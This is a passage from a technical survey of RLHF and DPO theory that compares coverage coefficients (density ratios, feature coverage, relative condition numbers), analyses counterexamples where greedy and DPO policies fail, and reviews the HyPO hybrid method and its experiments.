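Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this coefficient, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $\mu$. It equals 1 plus the $\chi^2$-divergence between the policy and the data, a distance that weights large ratios more heavily than the KL divergence does. Its role comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If a learned reward has error $e(x,y)$, then

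$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{C_1(\pi)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}.$$

Nothing in this inequality depends on the form of the reward, so it holds for neural networks as well as for linear models.

### One policy or every policy

The next question is which policies the data must cover. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the suboptimality gap into parts that answer it. They study sequences of decisions with observed rewards. For a single response, their decomposition reads

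$$V(\pi^\dagger) - V(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[r^*-\hat r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*-\hat r] \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big).$$

If $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward, the bracket is at most zero. The term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[r^*-\hat r]$ is the reward error on the comparison policy, and that policy does not depend on the labels. Jin and colleagues call this term intrinsic uncertainty and prove that no method can avoid it. The term with $\hat\pi$ is harder to control because the learner chose $\hat\pi$ using $\hat r$, and so tends to pick responses whose reward is overestimated by chance. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation. Such an error could favour any candidate policy, so bounding this term requires the data to cover all of them.

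This is the difference between single-policy and all-policy coverage. Pessimism removes the spurious term, so the sample size depends on $C_1(\pi^\dagger)$ or a similar coefficient of the comparison policy. Without pessimism, it typically depends on the maximum, $\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_1(\pi)$, and Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the greedy policy fails at every sample size. Huang and colleagues point out that a single-policy guarantee that holds for every comparison policy at once also applies to the data policy. Because the data policy has a coefficient of 1, the learned policy cannot be much worse than the model that produced the data.

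With $N$ possible responses to a prompt, at least one has probability $1/N$ or less in the data, so a policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of at least $N$. If the policy class is unrestricted, all-policy coverage is therefore at least $N$ for any choice of data.

### Feature coverage

A linear reward allows a much weaker requirement, because comparisons between some responses also give information about others. Let

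$$u_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)] - v$$

be the average feature vector of a policy, less a fixed baseline $v$. Feature coverage is its length under the inverse data covariance, $\|u_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. The policy's advantage over the baseline is $\omega^{*\top}u_\pi$, and the error in estimating it satisfies

$$|(\hat\omega-\omega^*)^\top u_\pi| \;\le\; \|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\|u_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

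The regression theorem bounds the factor containing $\hat\omega$. The other factor is feature coverage, where a small value means the comparisons often vary in the direction $u_\pi$.

The baseline $v$ matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses to one prompt, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so the data give no information about the weight of the first feature, which both responses share. The coverage coefficient of the response $(1,1)$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks if $v=0$, but is at most 1 for the same policy and data if $v=(1,0)$. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

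Zhou and colleagues consider this advice a heuristic. If $v=0$ and $\lambda$ is of order $1/n$, the coverage term can grow as $\sqrt n$ and cancel the whole gain from more data. They take $v$ to be the average features of a reference policy and bound feature coverage through a relative condition number,

$$\kappa(\pi,\pi_b) = \sup_w \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_b}\big[(w^\top(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(w^\top(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')))^2\big]}.$$

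Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy, and both expectations also average over prompts. For each weight vector $w$, the fraction compares squared reward differences between the policy and the baseline with those in the data. The coefficient is the largest value of this fraction over all $w$.

Nika and colleagues use a cruder quantity that does not depend on any policy:

$$\Lambda_R = \big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big\|_{\mathrm{op}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)+\lambda}}.$$

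The subscript "op" stands for the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. $\Lambda_R$ is thus the feature coverage of a unit vector in the direction about which the data are least informative. $\Lambda_P$ is the same quantity for the policy features $\psi$. Zhu and colleagues use $\Lambda$ differently in their lower bound, as a cap on the feature coverage of the optimal policy.

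### Four responses

Suppose that one prompt has four possible responses, with scores for accuracy and politeness as features:

| Response | Features | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| A, neither accurate nor polite | (0, 0) | 50% |
| B, fairly accurate | (0.6, 0) | 45% |
| C, polite | (0, 0.6) | 5% |
| D, very accurate | (0.9, 0) | 0% |

The developers draw both responses of each comparison independently from these shares. (Sometimes they draw the same response twice, which adds nothing to $\Sigma$.) In large samples the covariance matrix is

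$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1782 & -0.0162\\ -0.0162 & 0.0342\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.18 and 0.0324. With $\lambda=0$ and the data average as the baseline, the coefficients are:

| Policy | Largest ratio | Average ratio | Feature coverage | Relative condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 50%, B 40%, C 10% | 2 | 1.06 | 0.17 | 1.47 |
| Always B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
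| Always C | 20 | 20 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Always D | infinite | infinite | 1.5 | 2.75 |

Response D never occurs in the data, so both density ratios are infinite. Yet its feature coverage is half that of C, which annotators have seen. Comparisons of A with B are common and measure the weight on accuracy, which determines D's reward. If all rewards are nearly equal, 10,000 comparisons estimate D's advantage over the data average with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for C.

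The result relies entirely on linearity. The data contain accuracy scores of 0 and 0.6, and the model extrapolates to 0.9. If annotators stop caring about accuracy above 0.6, the estimate for D is wrong no matter how many comparisons there are, and its small standard error does not reflect this error.

In this example, all-policy coverage is infinite when measured by density ratios, but the largest feature coverage of any policy is only 3.1, reached by always giving C. The worst-direction quantity is $\Lambda_R = 1/\sqrt{0.0324} = 5.6$, and multiplying it by the length of $u_\pi$ gives an upper bound on feature coverage. The bound is 3.5 for both C and D because their feature vectors are equally far from the data average. It is close to the true value for C but more than twice the true value for D, so basing the sample size for D on the bound would require about five times as many comparisons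 as basing it on the true value.

### Which coefficients bound which

Take the average features of the data as the baseline, and let $\Sigma$ be the population covariance of pairs drawn independently from $\mu$. Assume that it is invertible, and set $\lambda=0$. The coefficients of a policy then satisfy

$$\|u_\pi\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \tfrac12\big(C_1(\pi)-1\big) \le \tfrac12\big(C_\infty(\pi)-1\big),$$

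$$\|u_\pi\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \kappa(\pi,\mu) \le \min\{C_\infty(\pi),\,4\Lambda_R^2\}.$$

The bound by $C_1$ follows from writing $w^\top u_\pi$ as the average over the data of $\pi/\mu - 1$ times the centred score $w^\top(\phi-\mathbb{E}_\mu\phi)$. By Cauchy-Schwarz, its square is at most $C_1(\pi)-1$ times the variance of the score at each prompt, averaged over prompts. This average variance is half of $w^\top\Sigma w$ because $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the feature difference between two independent draws. The bound by $\kappa$ holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The corollary of Zhou and colleagues has $\sqrt{d\kappa}$ where this argument gives $\sqrt\kappa$, up to the same constant, so the factor of $\sqrt d$ in their pessimistic guarantee is unnecessary.

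A finite largest ratio is therefore a stronger requirement than a finite average ratio, and both are stronger than finite feature coverage. Either the average ratio or the relative condition number $\kappa$ can be larger. In the example, $\kappa$ is larger than the average ratio for the mixed policy (1.47 against 1.06) and smaller for the policy that always gives C (10 against 20).

$\Lambda_R$ and the density ratios have no fixed order either. The policy that always gives D has an infinite density ratio but $\Lambda_R=5.6$. Conversely, in the tabular case, shifting all weights by the same constant does not affect comparisons, so $\Sigma$ has a zero eigenvalue. Without a ridge term, $\Lambda_R$ is then infinite even when the data match the policy exactly, unless one removes the shift, for example by dropping one indicator per prompt.

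The main guarantees differ in which coefficient they contain and in whether it refers to one policy:

| Method and source | Coefficient in the bound | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism with a linear reward, Zhu and colleagues | Feature coverage | The comparison policy |
| Pessimism with a linear reward, Zhou and colleagues | $\kappa(\pi^\dagger,\pi_b)$ | The comparison policy |
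| DPO with linear softmax policies, Zhou and colleagues | $\max_\pi \kappa(\pi,\pi)$ | Every policy in the class |
| Two-stage method and DPO, Nika and colleagues | $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ | Every feature direction |
| DPO with a $\chi^2$ penalty, Huang and colleagues | Average ratio | The comparison policy |

The coefficient for DPO is defined over pairs in which both responses are drawn from the same policy. Its largest possible value in the four-response example is 6.4, which linear softmax policies approach when they split their probability between C and D. Among the linear theorems, one that requires the data to cover every direction makes the strongest assumption, because it requires good data even about features in which no reasonable policy would differ from the baseline.

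### The dimension hidden in $\Lambda$

Nika and colleagues summarise their results in a table of rates, with $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for the two-stage method and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, next to a term for the KL penalty. The table leaves out the coefficients $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$, which multiply these rates in their theorems. The omission matters because these coefficients must grow with the dimension.

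The trace of $\Sigma$ is the average squared length of the feature differences. These differences have length at most 2, so the trace is at most 4. The trace is also the sum of the $d$ eigenvalues, so the smallest is at most $4/d$. Hence

$$\Lambda \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{4/d+\lambda}} \;\approx\; \frac{\sqrt d}{2}$$

when $\lambda$ is much smaller than $4/d$. This holds for every possible data set. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions is the best one can do, and each direction then gets only a share of $1/d$.

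A bound of the form $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ is therefore at least $d/(2\sqrt n)$, so bringing it down to $\varepsilon$ requires at least $d^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 250,000 comparisons, compared with 10,000 from the rate in the table. With $d=1{,}000$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it is 25 million, compared with 100,000. For DPO, the same substitution turns $d/(\beta n)$ into at least $d^{3/2}/(2\beta n)$.

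A larger ridge term does not help. It lowers $\Lambda$, but the theorem for the two-stage method also contains $\lambda F^2$. Leaving out constants and the curvature factor, which only make the bound larger, its square is at least

$$\frac{d/n+\lambda F^2}{4/d+\lambda}.$$

This fraction lies between $d^2/(4n)$ and $F^2$, so for every $\lambda$ the bound is at least the smaller of $d/(2\sqrt n)$ and $F$. Nika and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1. If $F\ge 1$, the bound is therefore vacuous until $n$ exceeds $d^2/4$. In the tabular case with all indicators included, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound never falls below $F$.

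Zhou and colleagues' bound for greedy planning has the same hidden dependence on $d$. Under uniform coverage, where every eigenvalue of the population covariance is at least $\xi$, the bound is of order $1/(\gamma\xi\sqrt n)$, with no explicit $d$, but they remark that $\xi$ depends on $d$ implicitly. By the trace argument, $1/\xi$ is at least $d/4$, so this bound also scales at least as $d/\sqrt n$.

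Single-policy feature coverage can avoid this growth, but only if the data give extra weight to the direction $u_\pi$. Suppose half the trace lies in that direction and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining $d-1$. The coverage of $\pi$ then stays constant as $d$ grows, while $\Lambda$ grows as $\sqrt d$. But for a unit vector in a random direction, the root-mean-square coverage is still at least $\sqrt d/2$. A developer who does not know in advance what distinguishes good responses should expect both the regression error and the coverage to grow with the dimension.

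### Whole responses and single steps

The density ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios at each of its tokens. Suppose the data policy chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, and the trained policy picks one of them 61% of the time. The largest ratio at each token is only 1.22, but over 500 tokens the largest ratio is $1.22^{500}$, about $10^{43}$, and the average ratio under the trained policy is about 18 billion.

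Not every policy has such ratios. The closed form for the KL-regularised optimum gives $\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \le e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward over whole responses to a prompt. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound is about 22,000 regardless of response length. It applies only to $\pi^*_\beta$, while all-policy coverage also depends on the ratios of the other policies in the class.

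Structure in the reward can also remove the exponential dependence on the number of steps. Suppose a task has $H$ steps with two actions at each, and the total reward is the sum of the per-step rewards. The policy that generated the data chooses each action by a fair coin flip, and the comparison policy always takes the first action. The density ratio over the whole sequence is then $2^H$. The total reward is linear in $H$ features, one for each step, and the comparison policy's feature coverage is $\sqrt{H/2}$. At $H=20$, the density ratio is about a million and the feature coverage is 3.2.

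For general decision problems, theorists measure coverage of single steps with

$$C_{sa}(\pi) = \max_h \sup_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. In the coin example $C_{sa}=2$ for every $H$. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the coefficient for whole sequences can be exponentially larger. It also has lower bounds showing that per-step coverage is not enough when annotators compare whole sequences, unless one makes further assumptions. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly assumes coverage of whole sequences for the optimal policy and refers to that result to call the assumption essential.

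A two-step task shows how per-step coverage can fail. Suppose the data contain only two sequences in equal proportion, the first action followed by the second and the second followed by the first. Each action appears half the time at each step, so $C_{sa}\le 2$ for every policy. Now suppose one action is better than the other by the same amount at both steps. The two sequences have equal total rewards whichever action is better, so comparing them can never show which action to repeat.

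Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a guarantee that depends on per-step coverage of the optimal policy alone. They modify a pessimistic actor-critic method, which alternates between a cautious evaluation of the current policy and an improvement of it, so that it fits the per-step rewards to comparisons of whole sequences. Leaving out logarithmic factors and approximation errors, the gap is of order

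$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\alpha_C}}\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{c_C\,H\,C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}\right].$$

The constants $\alpha_C$ and $c_C$ describe the Bradley-Terry model on total rewards between 0 and $H$.

Their conditions exclude the two-step failure. The total reward must be a sum of per-step rewards, each between 0 and 1, and the two sequences in a pair must be drawn independently from one behaviour policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. The class of candidate rewards must contain the true reward. The class of value functions, which predict future reward, must be nearly closed under the update that computes one step's value from the next, for every policy and every candidate reward. For such a behaviour policy, a lemma that Ren and Xie take from earlier work bounds the square of the average error in total reward under $\pi$ by $H\,C_{sa}(\pi)$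 times the mean squared error under the data. This replaces an exponential factor with a linear one.

Part of the difficulty may remain in the constants, because Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed and leave $\alpha_C$ out of the leading rate. If $1/\alpha_C$ behaves like the inverse curvature $1/\gamma$ of the logistic loss, it grows exponentially with the range of total rewards, which here is $H$.

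When each sequence has a noisy numerical score instead of being compared with another, the constants disappear and the gap is of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{sa}(\pi^*)/n}$. Ren and Xie prove a lower bound that matches this in $H$ and $n$, with deterministic transitions, two actions and $C_{sa}(\pi^*)\le 2$. The number of sequences must grow as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, while the known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when a reward is observed at every step. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to the information lost when one score replaces $H$ rewards.

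The additive form of the reward is essential here. Ren and Xie show that if a sequence counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ scored sequences, even with $C_{sa}(\pi^*)\le 2$. Multi-step proofs and calculations are often scored this way.

The advantage of per-step coverage also requires that different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot reaches one position by several routes. In the usual description of a language model, the state is the prompt together with all tokens so far, so different histories always lead to different states. At the last token, the state and action together contain the entire response, so $C_{sa}(\pi)$ equals the largest density ratio $C_\infty(\pi)$. Ren and Xie's bound then still contains the exponential factor. They note that one could weaken the coverage condition by testing the ratio only against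 functions in the relevant class, as feature coverage does for linear rewards.

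## Why methods without pessimism need broad coverage

A method without pessimism can choose a response whose reward it has overestimated by chance. In Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, this happens at every sample size, even though the data are sufficient to estimate the value of the best response accurately. Later papers cite the counterexample as evidence about PPO and DPO, although it involves neither algorithm.

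### A policy that depends on one label

The example has a single prompt, four possible responses and the true parameter $\omega^* = (-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 a total of $n-1$ times, compare responses 2 and 3 once, and never see response 4. The last two columns show the fitted rewards for large $n$, which depend on who wins the lone comparison of 2 with 3:

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if 2 wins | Fitted reward if 3 wins |
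|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third feature is zero for every response. Its weight of 0.9 only makes the weights sum to zero, as the theorem's assumptions require.

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons measure its weight precisely. This weight equals the reward of response 4, the best response. The only evidence about the first weight is a single comparison of responses 2 and 3. Response 2 has a reward one unit lower than response 3, but it still wins with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, and the estimate of that weight stops at about 1.36 only because the length of $\omega$ is capped at 2.

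The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, then chooses response 1 and falls short of response 4 by one unit. The chance of this event does not depend on $n$, so the expected gap approaches 0.27 as $n$ grows, and it stays above 0.26 for every $n \ge 2$. Whenever the first fitted weight is positive, response 1 outranks 4 and response 2 outranks 3, whatever the second weight is. A very lopsided run of the other comparisons can push the fit against the cap and make the first weight negative, but the chance of this never exceeds about 2%. The published proof uses a rougher estimate, which gives 0.13 for $n > 500$.

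Feature coverage explains the failure. With response 3 as the baseline, the coverage coefficient is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ for response 4, which is close to 1, and about $\sqrt n$ for responses 1 and 2. The product of a regression error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and a coefficient of $\sqrt n$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, so a guarantee that must hold for every response is vacuous at any sample size. A pessimistic method needs good coverage only of response 4, and Zhu and colleagues prove that its gap falls as $1/\sqrt n$ on the same data.

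The proof uses a different list of pairs for each $n$, because the share of comparisons between responses 2 and 3 is $1/n$, although the theorem's wording suggests that the greedy policy fails for all $n$ under a single sampling distribution. If that share were fixed at 1%, a data set of 10,000 comparisons would contain 100 between responses 2 and 3, and response 2 would win at least half of them with a probability below one in 100,000. The greedy policy would then almost never choose response 1 or 2. The theorem rules out any guarantee for greedy policies that depends only on the sample size, the dimension and the coverage of the best response, but it does not show that greedy policies keep failing as $n$ grows under a fixed sampling distribution.

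A poorly covered response is not necessarily dangerous. If response 2 were five units worse than response 3, it would win the only comparison just 0.7% of the time. Coverage coefficients don't reflect this because they depend on the features and the compared pairs, but not on the true rewards.

### From greedy policies to PPO and DPO

According to Huang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues show that the performance of PPO and DPO scales with all-policy coverage when policies are linear softmax functions. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe this dependence as inherent to DPO. They attribute it to a flaw that DPO shares with PPO. Given two responses with nearly equal fitted rewards, both methods favour the one that scores slightly higher, even if its estimate is much less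 certain. Zhu and colleagues' theorem predates DPO and concerns a policy with no KL penalty, so extending it to DPO requires several further premises.

In the linear setting with exact optimisation and shared features, PPO and DPO act on the same fitted reward as the greedy policy, apart from the cap. Without a cap, the fitted weight grows without limit in a direction measured by a single label. If response 2 wins its comparison, DPO keeps raising the first weight, and the combined probability of responses 1 and 2 approaches 1 for every $\beta$, provided the reference policy gives them some probability. DPO trained to convergence therefore fails on this example no matter how strong the penalty is. The two-stage method also fails if its reward model is unbounded. In practice, developers stop training before any weight becomes very large.

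With the cap in place, the expected gap depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%. For large $n$, the expected gap is 0.27 without a penalty, 0.30 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.40 at $\beta = 1$, and it approaches the reference policy's own gap of 0.55 as $\beta$ grows. The penalty increases the gap here because the reference policy often gives bad responses. If the reference policy instead gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of 0.1% each and divides the rest equally between 3 and 4, the expected gap at $\beta = 1$ is only 0.05.

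The remaining premise is the definition of coverage. Huang and colleagues assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by density ratios. In the example, response 4 never occurs in the data, so its density ratio is infinite. Response 3 appears once among the $2n$ responses shown to annotators, so its ratio is $2n$. The only policies with small ratios choose between responses 1 and 2, and with enough data the greedy policy does at least as well as any of these. The counterexample thus supports the claim about feature coverage, but it does not show that greedy policies fail when coverage is measured by density ratios. Showing that would require a different example, with data drawn from the reference policy.

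### How much a KL penalty can prevent

Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the fit overestimates one of them by 1. If this response has reference probability 0.001, the regularised policy gives it the probability

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{1/\beta}+0.999},$$

which is about 0.96 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.003 at $\beta = 1$. The shift costs no true reward as long as the response really is as good as the others, although the regularised gap is already 0.64 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the response is one unit worse than the others and the fit overestimates it by 2, the probabilities are the same, and the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ loses 0.96 in true reward.

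An overestimated response dominates the learned policy roughly when its apparent advantage exceeds $\beta\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is its reference probability. Making a response 100 times rarer raises this threshold by only 0.46 at $\beta = 0.1$. In the tabular case, the same change makes the standard error of the response's estimated reward ten times larger, because that error grows as $1/\sqrt{pn}$. The KL penalty thus grows much more slowly than the uncertainty it is supposed to guard against. Huang and colleagues replace it with a penalty based on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which grows faster.

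A larger $\beta$ prevents an overestimated rare response from getting most of the probability, but it also keeps the probability of good rare responses low, because the penalty has the same effect whether an estimated advantage is real or an error. If the rare response is better by 1 and the fit is exact, it still gets a probability of only 0.003 at $\beta = 1$.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with data drawn from the reference policy. One response is safe, with reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each. One of them has reward 1 and the other 0, and the model class contains two reward functions that differ only in which is which. A fourth response takes the remaining probability and has reward 0. In about 13% of data sets, neither rare response appears. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and an unlucky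 tie-break selects the wrong one. For $n = 1{,}000$, the DPO policy, which equals the exact two-stage policy here, behaves as follows:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the safe response | Probability of the overestimated response | Gap to the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.07 |
| 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.1% | 0.19 |

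The safe response has a density ratio of only 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee must nearly match it. DPO does not when $\beta$ is below $1/(2\ln n)$, which is 0.072 here. DPO can therefore fail under density-ratio coverage, which the example of Zhu and colleagues does not show.

A developer who knew the rewards could still avoid this failure by setting $\beta = 1/\ln n$, which makes the gap in this example about $1/\sqrt n$, as good a rate as a pessimistic method achieves. Huang and colleagues claim a failure at every $\beta$ and refer to a more elaborate construction for it. Adding a second prompt shows why such a construction can exist. Suppose this prompt has two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by $1/\ln n$, and the fit recovers this difference exactly. With $n$ comparisons per prompt, any $\beta$ below $1/(2\ln n)$ still allows the failure on the first prompt.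 Any larger value gives the worse response to the second prompt a probability of at least 12%, so the loss there is at least $0.12/\ln n$. At $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ this is 0.009, and halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons, whereas a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ would require only four times as many.

All of this assumes that the reference policy generated the data. But Barla and colleagues point out that developers often train smaller models on responses from larger ones. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. The KL penalty then keeps the trained policy close to the smaller model's original responses, which annotators may rarely have seen. It may also discourage responses that the data cover well.

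### A separation between DPO and the two-stage method

*The Importance of Online Data* argues that DPO needs stronger coverage than the two-stage method. The two-stage method samples from the policy during training, so it can estimate the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO controls the ratio to the reference policy only on responses in the data.

The proof for DPO uses one prompt and three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. Suppose the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, up to a constant, is too low by $e$ on the first two responses. Their probabilities are then smaller than in the optimal policy by the factor $e^{-e/\beta}$ (where the first $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm), and the third response receives everything that is left:

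$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - \exp(-e/\beta).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 gives the third response a probability of 63%, and an error of 0.01 still gives it 9.5%. Since its reference probability is zero, any positive probability makes the KL divergence infinite and the regularised objective minus infinity. More labels do not fix this. With a tabular policy, the DPO loss on these data depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities, so if that ratio is fixed, the loss is the same however much probability the third response gets.

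The result concerns the regularised objective. The loss in true reward alone is at most the probability of the third response times the range of the rewards, so for fixed $\beta$ it goes to zero as the error does. The result also requires a reference probability of exactly zero, and Huang and colleagues define the DPO objective to exclude policies that put probability outside the reference policy's support. Language models give every response some probability, however small. If a 500-token response has reference probability $e^{-1000}$, a policy that gives it probability 9.5% has a KL divergence of about 95. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 9.5 units of reward, which is finite but still far larger than any plausible gain.

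Such a policy assigns the response an implicit reward of about 100. A reward model with outputs between −1 and 1 could not do this, and the positive result for the two-stage method assumes bounded outputs. *The Importance of Online Data* acknowledges that the two-stage method would fail in the same way if its reward model's outputs were unbounded. It defends the assumption because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during PPO training, whereas DPO has no equally natural bound. Barla and colleagues do impose a bound on the implicit reward differences of their DPO-style policies. The separation between the two methods therefore comes partly from bounding the rewards in one and not the other. It disappears in the linear setting whenever both methods return the same policy.

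For rewards between $-R'$ and $R'$, the two-stage policy has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy. *The Importance of Online Data* uses this to bound the regularised gap by a constant times

$$C(2R'/\beta)\cdot\sqrt{\text{mean squared reward error}},$$

where $C(\kappa)$ is the largest density ratio of any policy within KL divergence $\kappa$ of the reference. The bound for DPO has the same form, with the largest ratio over all policies, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, in place of $C(\kappa)$.

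The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, but for a model that gives every response some probability, it is hardly smaller. Take the reference policy and move a share $m$ of its probability to its rarest response. This costs a KL divergence of at most $m\ln C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, so

$$C(\kappa) \;\ge\; C_{\mathrm{glo}}\cdot\min\{1,\ \kappa/\ln C_{\mathrm{glo}}\}.$$

When $R' = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the rarest response has probability $e^{-1000}$, the local coefficient is at least $e^{1000}/50$, which makes both bounds vacuous.

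The density-ratio limit $e^{R/\beta}$ for regularised policies gives a better bound. It applies to the learned policy as well as the optimal one if true and fitted rewards both have range at most $R$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the regularised gap is then at most

$$2\,e^{R/(2\beta)}\cdot\sqrt{\text{mean squared reward error}},$$

after removing any error that depends only on the prompt. For $R = 1$, the factor in front is 3.3 at $\beta = 1$ and about 300 at $\beta = 0.1$. So at a fixed $\beta$, with data from the reference policy, maximising the fitted reward minus the KL penalty succeeds on the regularised objective without pessimism or any further coverage assumption. The price is exponential in $1/\beta$, and the bound does not cover the bias that the penalty causes in true reward. Sharper analyses of the regularised objective also improve the dependence on $n$.

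*The Importance of Online Data* conjectures that covering only the optimal policy would not be enough for the two-stage method, since a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large density ratios. It does not show that the method needs local coverage.

### Adding policy samples to DPO

The hybrid method of *The Importance of Online Data*, called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), corrects this weakness of DPO with a KL penalty estimated on unlabelled policy samples. Its objective is

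$$\max_\pi\; -L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

In theory, the method would limit the KL divergence to $2R'/\beta$ and have the same guarantee as the two-stage method. Since $R'$ is unknown, the experiments use $\lambda$ as a tuning parameter.

The main experiment trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,900 comparisons and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries:

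| Model | Method | Win rate (standard deviation) | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

HyPO penalises KL divergence directly, so its lower divergence is expected. The win rates are more informative, but with three seeds the improvement for the smaller model is less than two standard deviations. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did when training continued for five passes over the data.

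A second experiment trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and evaluated the results on two chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, the average score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO but was 8.09 after HyPO. In this experiment HyPO, unlike DPO, used a length penalty, so the results do not isolate the effect of the KL term. The theory also assumes that the reference policy generated the data, but the responses in UltraFeedback do not come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

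The sampling slows training. One run on UltraFeedback took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO. HyPO's win rate on summarisation was also below published results for PPO. *The Importance of Online Data* suggests that coverage may therefore not explain all of PPO's advantage, and that a separate reward model might generalise better.

### When DPO can go beyond its data

The claim that DPO needs global coverage is about coverage measured by density ratios, and it allows arbitrary policies. With linear features, DPO can find a good response that never appears in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with a uniform reference policy and three responses, whose features are $(1,0)$, $(1/2,1/2)$ and $(0,1)$. Only the first two appear in the data. With reward weights 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which makes the third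 response the worst, but the argument requires the order used here.) Comparing the first two responses reveals the difference between the weights, which also determines how much better the third is. With $\beta = 1$ and an exact fit, DPO raises the third response's probability from 33% to 99%, and the second, which annotators usually preferred to the first, falls to 1%.

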